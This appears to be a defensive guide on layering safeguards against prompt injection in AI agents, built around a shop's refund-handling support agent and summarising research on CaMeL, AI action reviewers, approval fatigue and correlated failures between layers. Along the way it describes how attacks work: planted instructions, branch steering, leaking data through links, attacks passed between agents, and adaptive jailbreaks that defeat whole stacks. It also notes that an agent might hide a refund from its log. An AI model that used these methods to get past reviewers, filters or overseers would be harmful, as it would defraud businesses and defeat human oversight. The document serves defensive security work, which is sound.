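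*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the NCSC published in December 2025, explains why prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Training, marking untrusted text and scanning for attacks can make attacks harder, but these methods are attempts to add a distinction between commands and data that the model itself doesn't have.

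David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the agent has, and to constrain the agent with fixed rules in code. If a business can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

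This judgment about how the technology works is not proven, and the newest models do resist most known attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation in which only 0.09% of injection attempts succeeded against its latest models without additional safeguards. The testers had developed their attacks against an older model, so a fraudster who practiced on the current one might do better. Even at the reported rate, a fraudster who sent the shop 5,000 emails could expect four or five to work, so the shop's main concern is how much each success costs.

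### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. The shop would replace the database password that opens every customer's orders with an account that opens only the orders of the customer being answered. Short-lived credentials add a time limit. The shop's software issues one when an email arrives and cancels it when the agent finishes, so a stolen credential soon stops working. But an attacker who hijacks the agent during the task can still use it. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that revoking access after every task makes agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar each day.

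An agent doesn't need to hold credentials. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which the agent only proposes actions. A gateway, a separate program outside the agent, checks each proposal and attaches the credential if the proposal passes. The paper tries two fixed rules on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Under the first, anything the agent sends or books must go to a destination that the user named or that is already in the organization's directory. Under the second, risky actions, such as deleting a file, need a matching word in the user's request.

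The gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks that required the agent to change or send something (88.9%) and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The attacks it missed used approved destinations, for example by sending a phishing link to a real colleague. Ali and colleagues replayed recorded actions instead of running a live model, so the test measures what the gateway stops when an agent fully obeys an attacker, but not how an agent would respond when the gateway refuses an action.

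In a separate test on artificial requests, the gateway's policy blocked 78 more attacks than ordinary role-based permissions did. One rule, which keeps each client's data separate, accounted for 53 of them. The shop has no evidence for its third assumption, that the agent reads only the orders of the customer it is answering, so enforcing that limit in the database is probably its best first step.

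Tighter privileges can be very effective, but too much restriction can keep an agent from doing legitimate work. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites Progent, a system that checks each tool call against detailed rules and reduced attack success from 41.2% to 2.2%. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested a defense that withholds tools from the agent. No attacks succeeded in its banking tasks, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

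Privileges can also change during a task. Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, recommends reducing an agent's privileges as soon as it reads untrusted data. David C endorses a similar rule, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A customer may ask for a refund but may not grant one, so under this rule the support agent shouldn't be able to grant one after reading the customer's email, and something else has to make the decision.

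### Isolation and network limits

An isolated agent runs in a sandbox. After the task, the operator deletes the sandbox and anything an attacker left in it. This protection works only if nothing can escape the sandbox, including through services it shares with other systems, such as OpenAI's package service.

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing its permissions. For example, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker can use an agent's permission to send email to leak sensitive data in a plausible message. Isolation would therefore do little against false refunds at the shop, though it would help contain a hostile order-lookup tool. Isolation also takes upkeep. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

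Network limits control where data can go, usually by blocking all outside connections except those to a short list of destinations. An attacker can get around this by receiving data through an allowed destination, such as a public site where anyone can post files. Links can also leak data, because a web address can contain stolen data and opening it sends that data to the site's owner. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers stop agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already publicly indexed.

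### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one with tools and one without. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

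1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and emails the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program reaches the summary, the interpreter gives the notes to a second model that has no tools. The summary comes back as a value that the program can use but the planning model never reads.
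4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may see it. The summary inherits the restrictions on the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, private notes may go only to people who already have permission to read them.

If the notes contain an instruction to email the notes to an outsider, the second model may well follow it and write a nonsensical summary. But the model can't send anything, and the program has no line that emails an outsider. If the program takes an address from the notes and the address is false, the policy check in the last step can still block the email.

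*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested the design on systems in which a central agent hands work to several specialized ones. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even though the researchers had configured no policies for the last step. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, so they were too weak to measure how much CaMeL adds to a strong model.

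All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. One agent included untrusted text in its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planner can't read, and no attacks succeeded after that.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than an unprotected agent, and 13.4 points fewer with the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Most failures on the benchmark occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something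 unexpected, but CaMeL's program can only follow the branches already written. The program sometimes continued with data for the wrong dates or the wrong machine.

An attacker can also use false information to steer the agent into a particular branch of its existing plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and the adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement.

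Tallam and Miller point out further limits of CaMeL, which trusts the user's own request, roughly doubles the number of model calls, and needs a policy for every tool. A summary may also repeat a hidden instruction to its reader, who might follow it.

Because the support agent's requests come from strangers, it would have to treat the shop's own standing instruction as the trusted request and each customer's email as data. An email could then no longer make the agent look up other customers or write a false note, unless the plan already included such a step. But a customer who falsely says a lamp arrived broken would still steer the program to the refund branch.

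### Classifiers and AI review of actions

An input classifier is a model that scores text for signs of an attack before the agent reads it. An output classifier checks what the agent is about to send, for example to catch another customer's address. Both rely on new attacks resembling the ones in their training data. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* cites a study in which attackers bypassed all 12 defenses tested, with success rates above 90%.

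*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* found that putting markers around untrusted data barely reduced attack success, from 18.1% to 17.4%. When the attack was in a tool's description instead, success rose slightly with the markers, from 51.1% to 53.9%. A team that tested only attacks in ordinary data would have missed the tool-description attacks, which succeeded far more often.

AI review examines what the agent is about to do instead of what it has read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this kind of review in its auto mode. Actions that only read files, or edit files within the project, go ahead without review. A fast filter decides whether any other action looks dangerous, and a slower check reconsiders only the actions it flags. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in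 a session, a person takes over.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content that its tools returned. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into approving an action, and keeps instructions hidden in a file from reaching the reviewer directly. But the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer may not know whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

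In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced that to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's approval as covering the action. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

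The shop couldn't copy this arrangement directly. Claude Code's reviewer can rely on the user's messages because the user is trusted, but the messages sent to the support agent may come from fraudsters. A reviewer at the shop should see the refund rules, the order record and the proposed payment, but not the email.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

With human approval, a person reviews the agent's request before the agent can act. This works only if the person pays attention, and people stop paying attention when they have to approve too many requests, a problem called approval fatigue.

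Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

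Anthropic has an interest in these results because it was making auto mode the default in its product. The testers' own code was also not at risk, and people protecting their own work might be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may just click faster. Even so, if people in real use caught dangerous commands at three times the measured rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

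Behavior outside the experiment also suggests that people find the requests tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to review more carefully when they see a whole plan while they can still change it.

Tallam and Miller suggest reserving approval for actions that matter. They would require none for reading public data, a quick confirmation for changes inside the user's own files, and stronger approval for irreversible actions. At 500 emails a day, asking the shop's employee to approve even one in ten would mean 50 approvals.

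The employee also needs to see what the agent will do if they approve. In Brauchler's example, a person thinks they are approving a friend request, but the agent transfers money. The shop's approval screen should therefore get the amount, the card and earlier refunds from the payment company, and show the customer's original email instead of the agent's summary.

### What each layer assumes and costs

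| Layer | Assumption | What would break it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The team knows what each task needs. | An attacker misuses an action the agent needs, such as a refund. | Unusual tasks fail or wait for a person. |
| Short-lived credentials | An attacker can't act before the credential expires. | The attacker hijacks the agent during the task. | Recurring jobs need new permission each time. |
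| Isolation | The sandbox has no way out. | A shared service or a software flaw provides one. | Each new tool needs setting up. |
| Network limits | Approved destinations can't pass data to an attacker. | An approved site lets anyone post or collect files. | The agent can't use new sites. |
| Separating instructions from data (CaMeL) | The request is trustworthy, and the planner can foresee the steps. | Lies steer the program, or untrusted text enters another agent's instructions. | The agent completes fewer tasks and makes more model calls. |
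| Input and output classifiers | New attacks resemble old ones. | The attacker rewords the message. | Some honest messages are blocked. |
| AI review of actions | The reviewer can tell what the user authorized. | Vague approval seems to cover a dangerous action. | Some harmless actions fail, and others take longer. |
| Human approval | The person pays attention and sees the real action. | Too many requests, or a misleading summary. | Customers wait, and staff lose time. |

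### A stack that researchers measured

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defenses separately and together. Their system had six agents that analyzed financial documents, with one agent, the orchestrator, assigning the work. They defined 14 types of attack and wrote 50 versions of each. When the agents had only written instructions to reject unauthorized requests, 31.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% when all four defenses were in place.

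The first defense puts a digital signature and a record of origin on every message between agents. Another checks text entering or leaving each agent for the wrong format, excessive length or hidden instructions. The others restrict each agent to the tools for its role and watch for unusual patterns of messages. The table gives attack success by the route the attack took:

| Defenses | User's message | Tool output | Message between agents | Orchestrator |
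|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Text checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Watching for unusual patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defense did best against a different kind of attack, which is a good reason to choose layers threat by threat. Limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, though it seems weak in the table. It can't stop an attacker from misusing the tools an agent legitimately has. The drawbacks were modest. The text classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, and the defenses added about a quarter of a second to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

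The 4.2% is less reassuring than it looks, because Paul and Nandy chose the 14 attack types and their 50 versions in advance. They revised failed attacks to get past the written instructions but not the four defenses. A real attacker would study the defenses too, and they acknowledge that such an attacker may do better. The models they tested also date from 2024.

Weighting the last row by the number of attack types gives 3.2%, not the reported 4.2%, although the same method reproduces the 31.2% baseline. It is also surprising that signatures worked so well against attacks through messages between agents, because they prove only which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent can sign a hostile message as easily as a harmless one. The record of origin may explain some of the improvement. These problems don't cast much doubt on a large reduction against these particular attacks, but a team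 shouldn't use 4.2% as the remaining risk in its own threat model.

### Threats without a published defense

Some threats have no layer to choose from. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorts threats into 28 categories, by which of seven parts of the system they attack and over what period. The four periods are a single step, one session, several sessions, and an open-ended period for threats such as a hidden backdoor or a gradual drift in behavior. The survey found no published defense for seven of the categories:

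- attacks on the model itself that take effect later in a session, across sessions or over an open-ended period
- open-ended attacks through tools
- open-ended attacks through messages between agents
- attacks through suppliers that span several sessions or an open-ended period

Researchers have already documented attacks in three of the seven categories: open-ended threats involving tools, open-ended threats involving messages between agents, and supplier attacks that span several sessions. The real number may be higher, since the survey also counts six papers on open-ended threats to the model itself, including backdoors.

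"No published defense" here means that the survey found none in a fairly small sample of 18 papers on defenses. One person sorted all the papers, and the search left out most conference talks and companies' own security notices. However, the survey counted claimed rather than tested coverage, so some of the other 21 categories may be poorly defended too. For tool-based attacks that span several sessions, the only defense it found was human review.

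Because of the supplier gap, the shop would have no established way to catch the order-lookup tool if it behaved well for months and then began to misuse what it had learned. The shop can still limit what the tool can reach.

### Layers for the support agent

The shop should start with the refund decision. As in CaMeL, a model without tools reads each email and returns only an order number and a type of request from a fixed list. Ordinary code then looks up the order, applies the refund rules and either requests the payment or passes the case to an employee. The agent's notes contain no free text, so nobody can plant a promise in them.

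The payment software refunds only the card that paid, up to a total of $200 per order unless an employee approves more. It also has a monthly cap per customer and a daily cap for the agent. Suppose small refunds total about $2,000 on a busy day. A daily cap of $3,000 leaves some room and cuts the agent's maximum daily payout from $100,000 to $3,000.

To protect customers' data, the database returns only the orders of the person being answered, and the credential used to access it expires after each email. Replies use fixed templates and go to the address on the order. A fraudster who forges a customer's address therefore gets neither the reply nor the money. The order-lookup tool runs in a sandbox that can contact only the order database.

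An input classifier is worth adding as a source of warnings, as long as nothing depends on it. The shop can probably do without AI review, because the code already allows so few actions that there is little to review. This design makes the agent less flexible. For example, a customer who wants to exchange a gift without the buyer finding out will have to wait for a person.

The main remaining risk is false claims. A customer with real orders can say that the goods arrived broken and keep both the goods and the refund. With enough accounts, a gang could take up to $3,000 a day, or $21,000 in a week, until somebody noticed. The gang would also use up the daily cap, so honest customers would have to wait for their refunds. The finance manager should either accept that loss in writing or lower the cap.

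A dishonest employee could still approve false claims within their own cap. If the order-lookup tool runs on the supplier's computers instead of the shop's, nothing in this design stops the supplier from copying every order the tool looks up. The shop would have to move the tool to its own sandbox or accept that risk too.

The database rule and the reply templates also rely on the customer's address in the order record, so anyone who can change that address gets past both.

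## Checking whether the layers fail together

The shop can find some shared weaknesses, such as its reliance on the customer's address, by reading its own design. Others only show up in testing. Two filters from different companies may share no code and still miss the same emails, so the shop has to run the same attacks through each filter and count the ones that both miss.

### The multiplication argument

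A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to stop. Suppose an email filter misses 10% of attacks, a payment check misses 5%, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. The joint miss rate, which is the share of attacks that get past both layers, is the filter's miss rate multiplied by the payment check's miss rate on the attacks that the filter missed. If those attacks are neither harder nor easier for the payment check than attacks in general, it still misses 5% of them, and the joint miss rate is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. The two layers' misses are then independent. If there are more layers and all their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of all their miss rates.

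Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, which is no better than having one safeguard.

Most real layers are probably somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation r between their misses:

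joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives this from the definition of correlation. The first term is the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently, and the second is the amount added by correlation between their misses. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The worst case is 5%, because two layers together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. Testing each layer separately gives 10% and 5% whether the joint miss rate is 0.5% or 5%.

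Correlation matters more as layers improve. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss 0.01% if they failed independently, but with a correlation of 0.3 they both miss about 0.31%, or 31 times as many.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents. Some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program, each written by a different team, and accepted the majority's answer. This was supposed to work because separate teams would make different mistakes.

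*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

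Six of the programs never failed, and the rest each succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The students hadn't copied from one another, and shared failures occurred between the two universities as well as within them. They found the same parts of the problem hard. For example, four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers.

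Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and they concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure rates suggests, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The finding is hard to explain away, because the gap between 126 and 1,255 is far too large to be chance.

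### Yang's test of rules and AI judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) of the University of Lancashire asked the same question about controls that check an agent's actions before they run. Yang used 1,119 actions from three collections, of which 560 were labeled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions that deserved a warning.

One layer was a deterministic control, a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for fixed patterns. The other four were AI judges, general chat models that read the action and give a verdict. Three were Claude models and one was recorded as GPT-5.5. A miss was an action that a layer should have blocked but allowed or only warned about.

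| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3 |
| Rule layer and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.1 |

The rule layer was less accurate than the second judge, but adding it to the first judge left a quarter as many misses as adding the second judge did.

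The last column is Yang's own measure, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It gives the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint rate. If k independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, together they miss gᵏ. Solving for k gives:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges, g is 0.105, and the score is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Yang's 95% interval for that score is 1.2 to 1.5. For the rule layer and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the score is ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119), or about 2.1, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.5. A score slightly above 2 is not surprising with only seven joint misses.

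The measure can mislead when one layer is much weaker than the other. A layer that misses 50% of attacks and one that misses 5% would score 1.6 even if the weaker layer caught nothing that the stronger one missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result. That minimum is 1.0 and 1.06 for the two pairs in the table, so the difference between the pairs' scores is real.

Yang also found that improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

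### What Yang's result leaves open

The actions in Yang's study were fixed in advance and nobody was trying to get past the controls, so the joint rate of 1.3% describes only those 560 cases, not what a determined attacker could achieve. Someone who knows the 174 rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

The rules can also fail without an attacker. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems, which the rules hadn't been written to cover. They did much better on the other two collections, but developers had tuned the rules on one and patched them after seeing the other. Yang also ran the layers on another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases. There, pairing the rules with a judge scored only about halfway between the results expected from complete overlap and from independence. Yang concludes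 that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but did not establish that they are independent.

The results also depend on how one counts escalations, in which a layer refers an action to a person instead of blocking it. The GPT-5.5 judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If escalations count as catches, this judge missed only 1.4% of the dangerous actions and looks like the best of the four. If they count as misses, its miss rate is 9.8% and it looks ordinary. Yang lists five conclusions that reversed with this choice, though in some of them an effect only shrank. Each time, counting escalations as catches favored the judge that escalated most.

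Whether to count escalations as misses depends on the person who receives them. Yang had no data on that, but the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. A company whose reviewers do no better should count most escalations as misses. The rules paired with a judge were worth more than two judges under either way of counting. With escalations counted as misses, the rules with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1 layers, and any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4.

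### Whether a different AI model helps

Using a second judge from a different company helped little, if at all, in Yang's study. A DeepSeek judge overlapped with the Claude and GPT-5.5 judges about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with one another.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli calculated that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people often disagreed about the sentences too.

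Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint mistakes rose slightly. The models' error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second model may help more than a more unusual one.

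The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Both studies predate the current models, but Yang's results from this autumn give no sign that the overlap has gone away.

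### Seven safeguards and an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, show why it is hard to prove that working in the same way causes AI judges to fail together. They studied seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. The safeguards included a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two detectors that read the protected model's internal activity, and a filter for unlikely text. Unlike Yang, Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted the attack to each safeguard.

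For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers recorded which safeguards the attack defeated. The correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. On their own, these correlations look like strong evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack several times against the model with no safeguards. The results of these runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that level, so the correlations between safeguards could have come from the attack succeeding on the same requests each time. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this difference explained 71% of the association between the safeguards.

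So Alotaibi and Ahmed could show that the safeguards were not independent, but couldn't attribute this to a shared mechanism. Yang had the same difficulty. Hard cases explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses between AI judges, depending on the method. The cause matters when a company is choosing a replacement layer, because one that works differently won't help much with attacks that are hard for every layer. A company deciding whether its current stack is safe doesn't need to know the cause, since the attacks get through either way.

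Against the first attack family, the guard model seemed to be the one safeguard worth keeping. It let through 3% of attacks, compared with 74% when the model had no safeguards. But it let through 19% of attacks from a second family, even though that attack involved about a thirtieth as many attempts. A safeguard's strength against one kind of attack therefore can't be assumed to carry over to another, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend naming the attack beside any such success rate.

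They also attacked the safeguards together. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57% of attacks. When each safeguard was attacked separately, only 47% of the requests defeated all six, so the separate tests made the stack look safer than it was. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, although separate tests had suggested 60%. Some safeguards change what the model sees or how it answers, which can affect the others in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

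These results come from small 2023 models and cover jailbreaks instead of prompt injection, so the percentages won't carry over to a current agent, but the warning about adding up separate tests probably will. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a layered classifier pipeline that held existing attacks to a 0% success rate on one set of harmful requests, but an attack designed for the whole stack succeeded 71% of the time.

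### Measuring one's own stack

A team can measure most of this itself with a few hundred test cases and a spreadsheet:

1. List the evidence that each layer uses, and look for anything shared, like the supplier record in the payment example.
2. Collect attacks for every threat in the threat model, and label the correct response before running anything. Include subjects and languages that the layers weren't built for. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that classifiers trained on English miss attacks in Hindi. Add harmless cases to measure false alarms.
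3. Decide what counts as a miss. If any layer can escalate to a person, calculate every result both ways.
4. Run every attack past every layer, including attacks that an earlier layer would have stopped. Otherwise the later layers are tested only on what the earlier ones let through. Run the attacks with no layers too, because an attack that never works tells the team nothing.
5. Record which model answered each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version handled 50 of the 112 batches, usually without any other sign of the change.
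6. For each pair of layers, compare the measured joint miss rate with the product of the separate rates, and calculate the equivalent layers and the lowest possible score.
7. Remove one layer at a time and count the attacks that only it had caught.
8. Read every joint miss and write down what the layers would have needed to know to stop it.
9. Attack the assembled stack, and measure how many harmless requests it refuses.

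Suppose the shop tries this on its email classifier and its refund rules with 400 attacks. The classifier misses 60 (15%) and the refund rules miss 40 (10%). If the misses were independent, about six attacks would get past both layers, but the shop finds 24 (6%). The pair is equivalent to ln(0.06) ÷ ln(0.122), or about 1.3, independent layers, where 0.122 is the geometric mean of the two miss rates.

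Staff read the 24 emails and find that most are from real customers falsely claiming that goods arrived broken. The emails contain no hidden instructions for the classifier to find, and the orders satisfy the refund rules. Another AI judge reading the same emails would have no better way of knowing whether a lamp is broken. Requiring the customer to return the lamp before the refund would help more, because it would give the shop evidence other than the customer's word.

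Miss rates are for layers that are right most of the time, and some of the shop's controls don't need one. A database permission either limits the agent to one customer's orders or it doesn't, so engineers should test it directly and fix any exception they find.

The number of attacks in the test limits how low a joint miss rate the shop can demonstrate. If it runs 300 attacks and none gets past both layers, it can be about 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 attacks with the same result. The acceptable failure rate for life-critical software is far lower still. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for such software, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

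Even with 3,000 test attacks, that figure is reliable only if they resemble the attacks the shop will face. A fraudster who finds one of the 24 emails that get past both layers can send it again from another account instead of picking a new one at random.

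## Designing a red-team test that could prove the threat model wrong

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find out how it fails. In most red-team tests, the testers play the attacker described in the threat model and see whether the security layers stop the attack. A system can pass such a test even if its threat model is wrong, so a team also needs tests designed to refute the threat model.

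Suppose the shop hires testers and tells them that the attacker can only email the support agent. They send 1,000 hostile emails, the agent pays no false refunds, and the shop concludes that its design works. But a tester with more freedom might have phoned the support desk and persuaded an employee to change the email address on someone else's order, which would have defeated both the database rule and the reply templates. The hired testers couldn't have found this attack, because their instructions copied the attacker's limits from the threat model.

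The two kinds of test also lead to different repairs. Engineers fix a control that fails, but when an assumption fails, the team has to reconsider every layer that relied on it.

### From the assumption list to a test

A team can build the test from its assumption list:

1. For each assumption, write down the result that would refute it before testing starts. Afterwards it is too easy to explain an awkward result away.
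2. Give the testers the design, including the threat model, the rules in the code and the alerts that the monitoring system can raise.
3. Let the testers adapt. They should see how the system responded to each attempt, keep notes and try again.
4. Test the assembled system in its real setting, with the usual mail server, the usual staff on duty and a normal day's workload.
5. Start some runs with one layer already lost, as if an attacker had defeated it the day before.

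For the shop, part of the plan might look like this:

| No. | Assumption | What the testers try | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person writing is the customer who placed the order. | Take over a test customer's order by any route, including the phone. | The shop accepts a tester as the customer. |
| 3 | The agent reads only the orders of the customer it is answering. | Send requests to the database as if they controlled the agent. | The database returns another customer's order. |
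| 5 | Small refunds cannot add up to a serious loss. | Make false claims from 30 test accounts for two weeks. | The total passes $5,000 before anyone objects. |
| 6 | Replies are the only way text leaves the shop. | Try to get a marked phrase from a test order to an outside computer. | The phrase arrives by any other route. |
| 8 | The agent does not deliberately hide what it has done. | Give it ordinary cases that it cannot settle within its limits. | The agent issues a refund and leaves it out of its log. |

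No test could have disproved assumption 5 as originally written, because nobody had said how large a loss had to be to count as serious. The finance manager has to choose a figure before a test can show whether the assumption is wrong.

In the runs with a lost layer, a tester can write the email-reading model's output by hand, as if an attacker controlled it, without first having to fool the model. The tester then sees how much money the rest of the system pays out. Other runs could start with a hostile version of the order-lookup tool or an employee's stolen login. If losing any one layer lets the testers take more than the finance manager has accepted, the shop's layers don't provide defense in depth.

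### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early experiment on the third step, using an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside for the test. The new attacks, developed on office tasks, also worked on travel, banking and messaging tasks.

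CAISI also repeated its attacks, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. The average success rate for five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Success rates varied widely by task. The agent often ran a malicious program but seldom completed a large theft of files, though either could be a disaster for the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these percentages are now only of historical interest.

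Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Some add wording to the model's instructions, some train the model on known attacks, and some use a classifier to screen text. Two rely on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presented the paper at USENIX Security in 2026.

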